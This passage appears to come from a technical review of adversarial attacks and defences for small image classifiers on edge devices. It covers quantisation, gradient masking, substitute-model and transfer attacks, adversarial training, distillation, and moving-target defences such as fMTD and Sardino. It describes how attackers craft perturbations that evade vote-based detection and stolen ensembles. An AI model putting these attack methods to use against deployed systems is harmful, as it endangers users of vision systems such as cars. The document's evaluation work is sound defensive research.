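Quantisation has a better reputation as a defence. *David and Goliath* (Costa and Pinto, 2024) tested ten attacks on three small image networks, each in 32-bit, 16-bit and 8-bit versions, using NUCLEO-L552ZE-Q microcontroller boards. One network, ResNet-8, classified CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The other two detected people and diagnosed coffee-plant diseases. The table gives the accuracy on CIFAR-10 after some of the attacks.

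| Attack, and what it needs | 32-bit network | 8-bit network, attacked directly | 8-bit network, examples from the 32-bit one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.3% | 87.5% | – |
| ZOO (probabilities) | 24.7% | 87.5% | 39.6% |
| Square, max norm (probabilities) | 6.1% | 82.3% | 29.9% |
| Boundary (labels) | 7.7% | 6.5% | 69.7% |
| GeoDA (labels) | 11.0% | 13.0% | 66.2% |
| DeepFool (weights) | 6.6% | – | 78.4% |
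| AutoAttack (weights) | 7.1% | – | 9.8% |

AutoAttack combines four attacks, including two improved versions of PGD, and is the standard test on the RobustBench leaderboard. AutoAttack and DeepFool need exact gradients, which the integer format does not provide, so Costa and Pinto ran them on the 32-bit network and passed the resulting adversarial examples to the 8-bit one.

Costa and Pinto conclude from the direct attacks, and the distortion these required, that 8-bit networks are generally more robust, but they also find signs of gradient masking. ZOO estimates the gradient by moving one input value slightly up and then down and comparing the two outputs. If the movement is too small to change the rounded integer, the outputs are identical and the estimated gradient is zero. ZOO made no change to the images when attacking the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network. The Square attack, which tries random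 square patches, left the 8-bit network with 82.3% accuracy when aimed at it directly, but 29.9% when aimed at the 32-bit network and then transferred. A transferred attack should not work better than a direct one unless something is obstructing the direct attack.

The last column of the table varies widely, mostly because of where each attack stops. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, where the label changes, so a slight shift in the boundary undoes the attack. Its average Euclidean change was 0.08. Spread over 3,072 input values, that is about 0.0014 each, less than half a rounding step, so rounding can erase much of it. The PGD attacks inside AutoAttack keep raising the loss after crossing the boundary, and their examples survived. A sensible attacker would use these, so 9.8% is a much better guide than 78.4%.

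The main evidence that quantisation makes the network truly more robust is the size of the change needed to fool it. The Boundary attack needed an average Euclidean change of 1.38 to fool the 8-bit network and 0.19 to fool the 32-bit one. Costa and Pinto infer that images lie further from the decision boundary after quantisation. However, the transferred AutoAttack examples fooled the same 8-bit network on most images with an average change of 0.17. Much smaller changes can therefore cross the boundary, but the Boundary attack did not find them.

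They also report that on CIFAR-10 the gradients of the 32-bit and 8-bit networks are at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0.00. This is hard to reconcile with how well AutoAttack transferred. The comparison required converting the integer network back to floating point, which may have distorted the result.

In *Breaking TinyML*, Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) argue that such tests borrow attacks designed for full-precision networks and miss weaknesses specific to quantised ones. (TinyML means machine learning on microcontrollers.) In their own attack, the attacker feeds 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images to the device through its camera connection, records only the labels, and uses them to train a larger substitute network. The substitute agrees with the target on about 83% of inputs. The attacker then runs FGSM and PGD on the substitute with a perturbation limit of 8/255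 and transfers the resulting images to the device.

On 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, PGD lowered the 8-bit network's accuracy from 85.3% to 38.0%, and FGSM lowered it to 50.0%. Person detection accuracy fell less, from 86.1% to 75.7% under PGD and 73.4% under FGSM. Collecting the CIFAR-10 labels would take between half an hour and 3.4 hours on the three microcontroller boards timed, so the attack is realistic for someone who owns the product and has suitable images.

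The results undermine the idea that quantisation protects a network, but the claim that the attack is specific to quantised hardware is weak. The same PGD attack lowered the full-precision CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 84.8% to 40.2%. With 1,000 images, the 2.2-point difference between the two attacked networks could easily be chance. Huckelberry and colleagues instead base the claim on rankings, because their attack beats Square and ZOO on the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network but loses to them on the full-precision one. However, they took the rival scores from Costa and Pinto, whose max-norm Square attack changed pixel values by about 0.01, a third of the 0.03 that Huckelberry and colleagues allowed.

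Both sets of results fit the simpler explanation that rounding hides the gradient but leaves the adversarial examples in place. An experiment could settle this by attacking the 8-bit and 32-bit versions of one network, using the same images and the same budget of 8/255. Each version would be attacked directly, through the other version, and through a substitute trained on labels. If the lowest accuracy under these attacks is about the same for both versions, quantisation neither helps nor harms. An attack that hurts the 8-bit version far more than the 32-bit one would indicate a weakness specific to quantised networks, but neither paper reports such a result.

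### Measuring the deployed network

The safest procedure covers every route by which these two studies fooled a network:

1. Measure clean accuracy with the integer file that ships, on the device itself. Check that a desktop simulation gives the same labels as the board, so that attacks needing millions of queries can run on the desktop.
2. Attack the integer network directly, with at least one method that uses probabilities and one that uses only labels. Make each trial change larger than a rounding step.
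3. Craft examples with PGD or AutoAttack on the 32-bit twin, and on a copy of the integer network converted back to floating point. Round them to valid pixel values, confirm that they are still within the budget, and feed them to the integer network.
4. Train a substitute on the device's labels and transfer examples from that too.
5. Count an image as robust only if the network labels it correctly after every attack.

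Counting an image as correct only if the network withstands every attack on it can greatly lower the measured accuracy. Two attacks might each leave 40% accuracy, but if they fail on different images, accuracy against both could be as low as zero. The measurement is also less precise with fewer test images. A score of 40% has a margin of error of about three points either way on 1,000 images and almost seven on 200.

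The same test run should record the typical and slowest times per image, the peak working memory, and the flash storage used. Huckelberry and colleagues report query times that work out to about 245 ms per CIFAR-10 image on their slowest board, a NUCLEO-F401RE, and 36 ms on their fastest. On the slowest board, the undefended network would already be too slow for a camera taking ten pictures a second.

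### Adversarial training

The most reliable way to improve the fixed model is still adversarial training, which solves a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner part searches for the perturbation $\delta$ that most increases the loss for the current weights $\theta$. The outer part adjusts $\theta$ to lower the loss on the perturbed image. Training alternates between the two, so each weight update uses attacks computed against the latest version of the network.

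All this happens before the network reaches the device, so it adds nothing to the network's size or running time, but it makes training take more compute. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measure that compute in forward passes, where one pass means running the network once on an image. An ordinary training step takes the equivalent of about three passes. A training step with a ten-step PGD attack takes about 27, or nine times as much, mostly for the attack.

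A faster version uses a single attack step, but it can fail suddenly through catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to resist only the one-step attack and loses its robustness to PGD. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast method that collapsed in about half of its runs. With an added safeguard, none of four runs collapsed, and a ResNet-18 reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. The training loss does not reveal the collapse, so anyone using a one-step method should test the finished network with a multi-step attack.

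Costa and Pinto tried ordinary PGD adversarial training on their microcontroller networks before quantising them. Clean accuracy in the 8-bit versions fell from 87.5% to 81.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 91.0% to 78.5% on person detection, but only from 97.0% to 96.0% on coffee plants. Under transferred AutoAttack, the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network's accuracy rose from 9.8% to 73.2%. The average distortion implies an attack budget of roughly 1/255, so although 73.2% is numerically close to the best results in the field, it is little evidence of robustness at 8/255.

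The 32-bit version of that network scored 69.3%, which suggests that the benefit survives quantisation, but earlier work cited in the GuardAI overview found that much of it disappears. Costa and Pinto's evidence doesn't settle this, because they made the AutoAttack examples on the 32-bit network, and an attack fitted to the 8-bit one might do more damage. A manufacturer needs to repeat the test on its own integer model.

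### Why robustness costs clean accuracy

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, explain the cost by splitting robust error, the share of images for which some allowed perturbation produces a wrong label. An image can count towards it for either of two reasons. The model may get the image wrong before any attack, and the share of such images is the natural error. Or the model may get it right while a decision boundary lies within $\varepsilon$, so that an allowed change can carry the image across. The share of those is the boundary error. No image belongs to both groups, so the shares add up:

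$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}.$$

Clean accuracy is $1 - R_{\text{nat}}$ and robust accuracy is $1 - R_{\text{rob}}$, so the boundary error is the difference between the two accuracies. The best network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, so its natural error is 6.32% and its boundary error is at least 19.97%. Robust training mostly reduces boundary error, and it can lower the total error, $R_{\text{rob}}$, while raising natural error.

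Zhang and colleagues show how with an invented example. Suppose each input is a single number between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between negative and positive in stretches of length $\varepsilon$. A classifier that labels every stretch correctly makes no natural errors. But every input lies within $\varepsilon$ of a stretch with the other label, so an attacker can change every prediction, and the robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, but it has no decision boundary for an attacker to cross, so its robust error is also 50%. Training for robustness alone would therefore favour the classifier that always answers "positive".

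Their training method, TRADES, makes the balance adjustable. For a score $f$ whose sign gives the label $Y = \pm 1$, it minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\phi\big(f(X)\,Y\big) + \max_{\|X'-X\|\le\varepsilon} \phi\big(f(X)\,f(X')/\lambda\big)\Big],$$

where the loss $\phi$ is high when its argument is negative. The first term rewards correct labels on clean images. The second compares the output on a clean image with the output on its attacked version, without using the label, and so pushes decision boundaries away from the images. A large $\lambda$ favours clean accuracy and a small one favours robustness. Zhang and colleagues reported about 57% robust accuracy under white-box attack, in a setting where the defences in an earlier review reached no more than about 47%.

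The alternating stretches are an extreme case, because real photographs of cats and ships do not normally lie within a few pixel steps of each other, though some overlap exists. Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to label them, and the team judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the original object. Three people are a small panel, but the result suggests that no classifier can fairly be expected to label around 7% of the benchmark correctly at 8/255. The rest of the lost accuracy presumably comes from limited data and networks, and better training might reduce it.

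Papers on robust models often don't report the accuracy of a comparable ordinary model, so readers can't tell how much accuracy was lost by making the model robust. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) makes this comparison for 186 models from RobustBench. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, robust models had on average 7.6 points less clean accuracy than ordinary models of the same or a similar design. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the average gap was 17.5 points. A device that must tell dozens of road signs apart may therefore lose more accuracy than the ten-class CIFAR-10 results suggest.

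### What a small network gives up

Ordinary training has to put each image on the correct side of a decision boundary, while adversarial training has to do this for every image in a box around it that extends $\varepsilon$ in every direction. The boundary must then bend between boxes that nearly touch. A small network often cannot form such a complicated boundary, so protecting some images means misclassifying others.

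Bartoldson and colleagues measured how robustness grows with size by training networks of 6 million to 316 million parameters. They fitted the loss with

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training images and $E$ the loss that remains at any scale. With their fitted values, $A = 6.69$ and $\alpha = 0.24$, shrinking a network from 366 million parameters to 6 million raises the loss by about 0.10. By their conversion from loss to accuracy, that costs about 7 points of robust accuracy. At 100,000 parameters, a plausible size for a microcontroller, the cost would be about 27 points. This last figure lies far outside the range they tested, and it may be too optimistic. Small networks trained on large datasets did worse than the formula predicts, and the team left those runs out of the fit.

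More training data can make up for some of the lost size. A network half the most efficient size needs only about 10% more training computation to reach the same loss. But the formula adds its terms together, so extra data can remove only the data term. With the fitted values, a network below roughly ten million parameters could not match the team's best result, however many images it trained on.

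Today's benchmark leaders are much larger than that. In Bunzel's comparison of models published up to 2024, the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is 75.28%, with 93.6% clean accuracy. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) achieved this in *MeanSparse* by modifying the 366-million-parameter network from Bartoldson and colleagues after training.

| Network | Parameters | Memory at one byte each | AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255 |
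|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 with MeanSparse | 366 million | 366 MB | 75.28% |
| WideResNet-94-16 | 366 million | 366 MB | 73.71% |
| WideResNet-82-8 | 79 million | 79 MB | 71.59% |
| ResNet-18, one-step training | about 11 million | about 11 MB | 50.45% |

The drop in the last row is only partly due to size. The larger networks also trained against a stronger attack and on more artificial images, up to 300 million different ones for the WideResNet-94-16.

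Even stored at one byte per parameter, the leading network is about 700 times too large for the 512 KB of flash on the MAX78000 microcontroller. It would also run too slowly. The training costs that Bartoldson and colleagues report imply about 290 operations per parameter for each image, or about 106 billion operations per image. At its advertised 30 billion operations a second, the MAX78000 would need about 3.5 seconds to process an image 32 pixels wide. A large Jetson board could hold the network, but keeping up with a camera at 30 frames a second would require more than 3 trillion operations a second, even for images this small. The ResNet-18 would fit in the 16 MB of flash on the Himax chip, but not in the flash on the MAX78000.

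MeanSparse may be more useful on a small device than the network it is added to. For each channel of a layer, it measures the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the values over the training set. While the network runs, it replaces any value within a chosen multiple of $\sigma$ from the mean with $\mu$ and leaves the rest unchanged. Amini and colleagues report almost no overhead and nearly the same clean accuracy. Small changes within this range don't affect the output, so the gradient there is zero, as with rounding, and some of the 1.6-point gain could be gradient masking. An attack that ignores the operation when computing gradients but applies it when testing the result would be a good check.

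### Passing robustness from a large network to a small one

Robust distillation uses a large robust network, the teacher, to train a small one, the student. A common form of the objective is

$$\min_{S}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[(1-w)\,L\big(S(x), y\big) + w\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x)\,\|\,S(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

Here $T$ and $S$ are the teacher's and student's output probabilities, and KL measures how far apart they are. The perturbation $\delta$ comes from an attack on the student, and $w$ sets the weight of the teacher's outputs. The student learns to produce the same output on an attacked image as the teacher produces on the clean one.

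The teacher's probabilities are an easier target than the bare label. For a blurred cat they might be 60% cat and 35% dog, and a small network that tried to be certain of "cat" across the whole box would waste capacity on a hopeless case. The teacher runs only during training, so the device stores and runs nothing extra. The student's size still limits how much it can learn, so the fair test is against a network of the same size that had direct adversarial training with the same data. (A different use of distillation makes several students disagree with one another, for defences that rotate models.)

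Defensive distillation, an older method with a similar name, trains a student on softened probabilities from an ordinary teacher and uses no adversarial examples. It is not a substitute. In Costa and Pinto's tests, the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that succeeds, needed an average Euclidean change of 0.26 on the 32-bit CIFAR-10 network, the same as with no defence. PGD adversarial training raised that to 0.66. Defensive distillation did give the 8-bit network 65.7% accuracy under transferred AutoAttack, but given the Carlini–Wagner result, this high score looks like gradient masking.

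To find the static baseline, an engineer can train or distil several networks that fit the device, with different sizes and values of $\lambda$, then prune and quantise each one and run the full set of attacks. This gives a curve of clean accuracy against robust accuracy, and a dynamic defence should have higher robust accuracy than the curve at the same clean accuracy. Comparing a switching scheme that has 80% clean and 40% robust accuracy with a fixed model that has 88% and 30% does not show that switching is better, because training the fixed model with a smaller $\lambda$ might give 80% and 45%. The fixed networks should also get the same training data and computing time as the dynamic defence's whole pool of networks.

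## Generating fresh models on the device

After leaving the factory, a device can make new models using random numbers that an attacker never learns. This limits how long a stolen factory model stays useful, because it is then only a substitute model for the ones the device runs. The device can make new models by retraining the factory model, which takes minutes per model, or by generating the weights with a second network, which takes a fraction of a millisecond.

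### Retraining copies of the factory model

Song, Yan and Tan (2019), in *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples*, built a retraining system called fMTD, short for "fork moving target defence". They assume that the attacker has the factory model and its training data but cannot break into the running device or learn its random numbers. The device makes each new copy, or fork, in three steps:

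1. It copies the factory model and adds a random number to every weight. For a weight matrix $M$, it draws these numbers uniformly between $w\min(M)$ and $w\max(M)$.
2. It retrains the altered copy on stored training data until accuracy on a separate validation set has not risen for five passes through the data.
3. It keeps the weights from the pass with the highest validation accuracy.

The setting $w$ controls how far the weights move. If a matrix has weights from −0.5 to 0.5 and $w$ is 0.2, each weight moves by up to 0.1. A larger $w$ makes the forks differ more but lengthens the retraining. On CIFAR-10, retraining took 11 passes at $w = 0.1$ and 18 at $w = 0.3$, compared with 44 for a network that started from random weights. On road signs the reduction was smaller, from 22 passes to 12 or 13.

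A Jetson AGX Xavier took about 45 minutes to make 20 forks for road-sign recognition, or 135 seconds each. An electric car could do this while charging overnight. The Jetson Nano, a smaller board with 4 GB of memory, took 51 minutes to make 20 forks of a simpler network that recognises hand signs.

Microcontrollers lack the memory to generate fresh models. Judging by its layer sizes, each road-sign network has at least 1.1 million weights, so 20 forks occupy at least 23 MB at one byte per weight, more than the Himax chip's flash can hold. The 34,799 training images would take another 107 MB uncompressed. For devices this small, the manufacturer could make different forks for each unit before shipping it. Song and colleagues regard this as a weak form of moving target defence because the forks never change.

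### How well old attacks work on new models

The team trained separate base networks on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and German road signs, and ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on each. All the adversarial examples fooled the base networks. For each dataset, the team then trained a new network with the same architecture and gave it the same examples, which fooled it 6.7% of the time on MNIST, 17.3% on CIFAR-10 and 7.2% on road signs. The CIFAR-10 network mislabels about a fifth of clean images, so part of the 17.3% may be ordinary mistakes.

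These rates are low partly because of how the team set the attack. To make a network output a chosen wrong label $t$, the Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that minimises

$$\|\delta\| + c\,\max\Big\{\max_{i\neq t} Z_i(x+\delta) - Z_t(x+\delta),\; -\kappa\Big\},$$

where $Z_i$ is the network's score for class $i$ and $c$ balances the two terms. The second term stops falling once the wrong label leads by $\kappa$. The main tests set $\kappa$ to 0, so the attack has no reason to go beyond the decision boundary. Retraining moves the boundary a little, which is enough to undo many of these attacks. Rounding had the same effect on DeepFool in Costa and Pinto's tests of 8-bit networks.

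The average Euclidean size of the perturbations on CIFAR-10 was 0.4. A max-norm budget of 8/255 allows a Euclidean change of up to 1.74 on CIFAR-10 images, more than four times as much. When Song and colleagues raised $\kappa$ on CIFAR-10, both transfer and distortion increased. They kept $\kappa$ at 0 because they wanted changes that people would not notice, and at $\kappa = 95$ the attack could erase a digit completely. But an attacker can choose a value between 0 and 95, and someone who prints a fake logo on a sign has little reason to use the smallest possible change. The rates of 7% to 17% are therefore close to the best case for the defence.

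### Voting among 20 forks

Since some attacks still fool a new network, fMTD runs each image through up to 20 forks and compares their labels. If too small a share of the forks agree on the most common label, the device flags the image as adversarial. The strictest setting flags any disagreement. When the device works alone, it outputs the most common label even if it has flagged the image.

A vote is most useful when the networks fail on different images. To check whether they do, the team trained 20 new networks for each dataset and gave them 570 adversarial examples. All 20 agreed on 49% of the examples, and in 99.5% of those cases they were all correct. If each network had failed independently at the rates above, all 20 would have been correct on only about 17% of the examples. The failures therefore cluster, with many examples fooling no network and others fooling several at once. The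 majority is still right as long as an example fools fewer than half the networks, but the vote is weaker than it would be if the networks failed independently.

Detection rose from around 50% of attacks with three forks to more than 90% with 20. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed. On road signs it was about 97%, compared with 96.6% for the base network. However, forks also disagree about ordinary images that are hard to classify. On CIFAR-10, the strictest setting flagged more than 20% of clean images, but requiring only 60% agreement reduced this to 5–10%.

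### What "successful defence" means

The main score in this work is the successful defence rate, the share of adversarial examples that do not lead to a wrong final label. The team calculates it in two ways. In the autonomous version, the forks' vote decides every label. In the other, the device hands each flagged image to a human operator, and the calculation assumes that the operator never makes a mistake. If the device flags a share $d$ of the adversarial examples, and the vote is right on a share $v$ of the rest, the rate with an operator is

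$$d + (1-d)\,v .$$

A device that flagged every image would have a defence rate of 100% without classifying anything. Song and colleagues point this out, and they also report the false-positive rate, which is the share of clean images that the device flags.

The successful defence rate with an operator is therefore not robust accuracy. In the hand-sign test on the Jetson Nano, the rate was 81.3% with the forks alone and 100% with an operator. The autonomous rate, which is closer to robust accuracy, reached 98% on both CIFAR-10 and road signs with suitable values of $w$, though only against the minimal-change attack.

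Many edge devices have no operator. A car has a driver, but at 100 km/h it travels about 28 metres in the second or so that a driver might need to look up and respond. False alarms would also be frequent. On road signs, fMTD with an operator reached more than 99% clean accuracy and a defence rate of nearly 100% at a false-positive rate of 4%. A sign that stays in view for two seconds at 30 frames a second produces 60 images, so at this rate the device would flag an average of 2.4 images of every ordinary sign. The share of alarms that are false grows as attacks become rarer. In practice the flags would probably cluster on the signs that are hardest to read. It would be more informative to report the shares of attacked images that are labelled correctly, labelled wrongly and flagged.

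### Stopping the vote early

Running 20 networks on every image is wasteful when the first few agree. fMTD can instead run them one after another:

1. Run three randomly chosen forks.
2. If the share that agree is above a threshold, accept the image as clean and stop.
3. Otherwise, run one more randomly chosen fork and check again.
4. If all 20 have run without enough agreement, flag the image.

The output is the most common label so far. In the preprint of the fMTD paper, Song and colleagues report that this took about 20% of the time needed to run all 20 forks together when the threshold was 50%, and about 50% of the time when all the forks had to agree. The published version gives separate figures for clean and adversarial images:

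| Images | Threshold | Average forks used | Time, relative to running all 20 together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 50% | 3.0 | 30% |
| Clean | 100% | 4.1 | 40% |
| Adversarial | 50% | 3.3 | 32% |
| Adversarial | 100% | 13.4 | 130% |

The last figure is above 100% because a graphics processor runs networks less efficiently one at a time than in a group. At a threshold of 100%, the vote can end only after three forks agree or after all 20 have run, so an average of 13.4 forks implies that about 39% of the adversarial images passed as clean after the first three. Many of those images will have received the right label anyway. On road signs, at a false-positive rate of 4%, stopping early lowered the successful defence rate by 2.2 points.

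With early stopping, the device takes longer per image under attack, even when the vote defeats the attack. *DeepMTD* (Song, Yan and Tan, 2021), which extends the same system, measured this effect with the Jetson boards in their high-power modes. On the Nano, the average time per image rose from 3.5 ms when no images were adversarial to 10.9 ms when all of them were. On the Xavier, it rose from 0.5 to 1.5 ms. If an engineer plans around the average time for clean images, the device could therefore miss deadlines during an attack.

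These times are also for batches of 100 images, and a device with a live camera has to wait for each batch to fill. In the 2019 paper's example, a camera takes 120 pictures a second and the device processes them 20 at a time with all 20 forks. Collecting the batch takes 167 ms and processing it takes 86 ms, so the first picture gets its label after 253 ms. An engineer would need timings for single images to show that a defence meets a 33 ms deadline.

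To save power, the extended system can also run the first three forks in the Xavier's low-power mode and switch to high power only if they disagree. This took an average of 1.4 ms with no attacks and 2.4 ms when every image was adversarial. The reported power draw on clean images was 4.83 W, but the same board drew 7.99 W when it stayed in low-power mode. Nothing in the design explains why adding a high-power mode would lower the draw, so the power saving should be measured again.

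### An attacker who makes their own forks

The 2019 paper puts attacks designed against fMTD itself outside its threat model. That is a large gap for a defence that appeals to Kerckhoffs's principle, and *DeepMTD* partly fills it. In the new test, the attacker steals the factory model and training data, makes 20 forks by the same method as the device, and searches for one perturbation that fools all of them. The search minimises

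$$\|\delta\| + c\sum_{k=1}^{20} L_k(x+\delta),$$

where $L_k$ is the second term of the Carlini–Wagner formula, calculated for fork $k$. A perturbation that works on 20 slightly different networks cannot depend on the exact position of one decision boundary, so it should also transfer better to a network that the attacker has never seen.

| Dataset | Examples made on the base network: success on a new network | Examples made on 20 forks: success on a new network | Examples made on 20 forks: success on the majority of those forks |
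|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 6.7% | 38% | 50.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 17.3% | 52% | 57.2% |
| Road signs | 7.2% | 51% | 52% |

The attacker in the middle column has no access to the device's forks and knows only how they are generated. On road signs, that knowledge made the attack about seven times as successful against a single new network. With an operator and a false-positive rate of about 2%, the successful defence rate fell from 98.9% to 72%. The test used 100 images per dataset, so the 72% has a margin of error of about nine points, but the drop is far too large to be chance.

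The attack also casts doubt on whether unflagged attacks are mostly harmless. With 20 forks at $w = 0.3$, the vote correctly labelled every adversarial example from the simpler attack that the device failed to flag. For the new attack on road signs, it correctly labelled only 16.7% of the unflagged examples. That works out to one image out of six, which is too small a sample for a precise rate, but the five errors show that forks can agree on a wrong label.

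Starting from random weights seems to help. When the team trained the device's networks this way, the defence rate on road signs was 99% at a false-positive rate of 4%. Based on the number of passes, the Xavier would need roughly 80 minutes to train 20 networks this way, instead of 45. However, the attacker's examples appear to have come from forks of the factory model. An attacker who knew about the change would also train their own networks from random weights, and their examples might then transfer more often.

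*Morphence-2.0* (2022) addresses the same weakness in a related defence, noting that adversarial examples usually transfer well between models made from one base model. Its method also perturbs the base model's weights, but then retrains each copy on different data and adversarially trains some of them. Using different data is a sensible way to make the copies disagree, but a small device would have to store or download it all.

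New models are less effective against a universal perturbation, a single pattern that works on many images. Song and colleagues made one for road signs. It fooled the base network on 38% of images and a new network on 37%, so changing the weights alone barely helped. The full system, with 20 forks and an operator, had a defence rate of 84% with 5% false positives and 95% with 11%. The undefended network already scores 62% under the same attack, so the improvement is smaller than those rates suggest.

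### Generating weights with a hypernetwork

If a car makes new forks only when it is parked, an attacker who obtains the current set can use it until the car next parks. Song, Yan and colleagues (2022) designed *Sardino* to replace the networks for every frame. It uses a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights for another network. The hypernetwork takes 256 random numbers as input. An encoder turns these into three short codes, one for each layer of a small road-sign classifier, and a separate generator turns each code into the weights for its layer.

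The hypernetwork produces 100 classifiers in about 10 ms on a Jetson AGX Xavier, or 0.1 ms each. This is about 1.35 million times as fast as retraining, and the device does not need to store training data. As in fMTD, the classifiers vote, and the device sends the image to an operator if too few agree.

Training happens before the device ships and uses three losses. Let $\theta$ be the weights that the hypernetwork generates, $f$ the resulting classifier and $F_i$ its score for class $i$:

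$$J_1 = L\big(f(x;\theta),\,y\big), \qquad J_2 = e^{-\mathrm{Var}(\theta)}, \qquad J_3 = F_y(x') - \max_{i\neq y} F_i(x') + \|\delta\|_2 .$$

The hypernetwork minimises $J_1 + J_2$, where $J_1$ is low when the classifiers it generates label images correctly and $J_2$ is low when their weights vary a lot from one random input to the next. A separate attack network turns random numbers into a perturbation $\delta$ and adds it to the image to make $x' = x + \delta$. It minimises $J_3$, which is low when a small perturbation makes a wrong class score higher than the right one. The two networks train together. The training averages $J_1$ over the attack network's random inputs, which implies that the classifiers also learn from attacked images.

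None of the three losses directly measures whether an adversarial example for one generated classifier also fools another. $J_2$ measures variation in the weights, but two classifiers can have very different weights and identical outputs, for example if they have the same filters in a different order. Any adversarial example for one would then fool the other, even though they would count as diverse under $J_2$.

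The generated classifiers are accurate on clean images. In a test of 100,000, accuracy on the German road signs ranged from 94.6% to 96.9%, compared with 96.6% for a conventionally trained network. A vote among 100 classifiers beat the conventional network by about half a percentage point. At 100 classifiers per frame and 30 frames a second, a car would use 100,000 in 33 seconds, so it would eventually use some that are worse than any in the test. The other 99 in the group would normally outvote a bad one.

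The hypernetwork is large compared with the classifiers it generates. The last layer of each generator has 64 inputs, so it needs at least 64 parameters for every weight it produces. That is manageable for a classifier with two convolutional layers. To generate an 11-million-parameter ResNet-18, the same design would need more than 700 million parameters, about twice as many as the largest robust network in the benchmark comparison. Sardino's speed therefore depends on using very small classifiers, which individually have little capacity to resist attacks.

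### Choosing how many networks to run

More classifiers give a better defence but take longer, so Sardino adjusts the number for each frame. A detector first finds the signs in the picture and crops them out. If the camera takes $r$ frames a second, the detector needs $t_d$ seconds and there are $k$ signs, the time available for each sign is

$$\frac{1/r - t_d}{k}.$$

If a frame lasts 33 ms and the detector takes 15 ms, a single sign gets 18 ms, while nine signs get 2 ms each. The planner then uses a decision tree, a set of learned if-then rules, to predict how long each ensemble size would take, based on the graphics processor's workload and power draw over the previous 100 ms. It picks the largest ensemble that should finish in time, between three and 100 classifiers. More than 100 classifiers often used up the board's memory.

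Predicted times on the Xavier were usually within 2 ms of the actual times. When Song and colleagues drove a car with the system around Singapore, the average processing times were 33.0, 40.4 and 50.5 ms, against targets of 33, 41.7 and 50 ms. Averages this close to the target mean that many individual frames finish late, because the planner leaves no margin for error. Aiming about 2 ms below the deadline would prevent most of these overruns, but with a few fewer classifiers. On the Jetson Nano, the typical error ranged from 1.5 to 11.6 ms, depending on which workload the team used to train the decision tree. An error of 11.6 ms is more than a third of a 33 ms frame.

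The planner cannot help if the detector is too slow. With 512 by 512 pixel images, detection alone took more than the 33 ms allowed, so the system missed its deadline even with three classifiers.

An attacker might also exploit the planner by putting up several extra objects that look like road signs. This would increase $k$, which shortens the time for each sign and shrinks the vote on the one that matters. The road tests measured only timing and did not cover this attack or any adversarial signs. A separate test on recorded video checked whether the vote could flag mailboxes and shop signs that the detector had mistaken for road signs. Song and colleagues argue that their digital attack tests give a lower bound on Sardino's performance against real stickers, because a digital attacker can alter every pixel. But a sticker can change the pixels it covers by much more than a subtle digital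 attack does.

### Sardino's defence rates

In the main attack tests, the attacker has the training data but not the hypernetwork, and trains a substitute model to craft the adversarial examples. The table shows successful defence rates, with Sardino's measured at a false-positive rate of about 2%. The first results column gives the share of images on which the attack failed to fool the attacker's own substitute.

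| Attack | Substitute model, no defence | Adversarially trained network | Sardino, with an operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2.6% | 35.7% | 96.3% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0% | 25% | 97.5% |
| Universal perturbation | 55% | 85% | 91.5% |
| Adversarial patch | 66.9% | 68% | 88.2% |

Sardino's advantage over adversarial training is largest for FGSM and Carlini–Wagner, which tailor the perturbation to each image, and is only 6.5 points for the universal perturbation. The comparison favours Sardino because its score includes flagged images that the hypothetical operator labels correctly, while a single network has no vote and so can't flag images. Song and colleagues give no perturbation budget for these attacks, so their figures for adversarial training can't be compared with the benchmark results at 8/255.

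The defence is much weaker if the ensemble in use leaks. An attacker who has it can craft examples that evade detection 52% of the time at a false-positive rate of 1.1%, and 37% at 5.2%. Voting among many networks therefore provides only part of the protection, and the rest comes from keeping the current weights secret.

An attacker who steals the hypernetwork but not the random inputs can generate their own ensembles and craft examples against those. Defence rates in this test were well above the 48% and 63% that remain after a leak, which is good evidence that the random inputs act as a key. However, the hypernetwork's speed also helps the attacker, who can generate thousands of classifiers in a second and search for a perturbation that works on nearly all of them, as in expectation over transformation.

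Replacing the ensemble for every frame may also be unnecessary. A printed sign's average success rate is the same whether the weights change 30 times a second or once a minute. Faster replacement helps only against an attacker who can read the ensemble out of a running car and use it almost immediately. Song and colleagues assume that no attacker can do this for each new ensemble. Slower replacement also leaves time for testing. The Xavier takes 7.2 seconds to check 100 classifiers on 4,410 validation images, so a car that changes its ensemble every 7.2 seconds could reject bad classifiers before using them.

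To investigate an accident, engineers would need to know which networks were running. The car needs to log only the random seeds, which take up 5.5 MB an hour, because the hypernetwork can rebuild the ensembles from them. This makes the log sensitive, since anyone with the seeds and the hypernetwork can also rebuild the ensembles. Old seeds are harmless only if they don't help an attacker predict new ones.

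### Tests by other researchers

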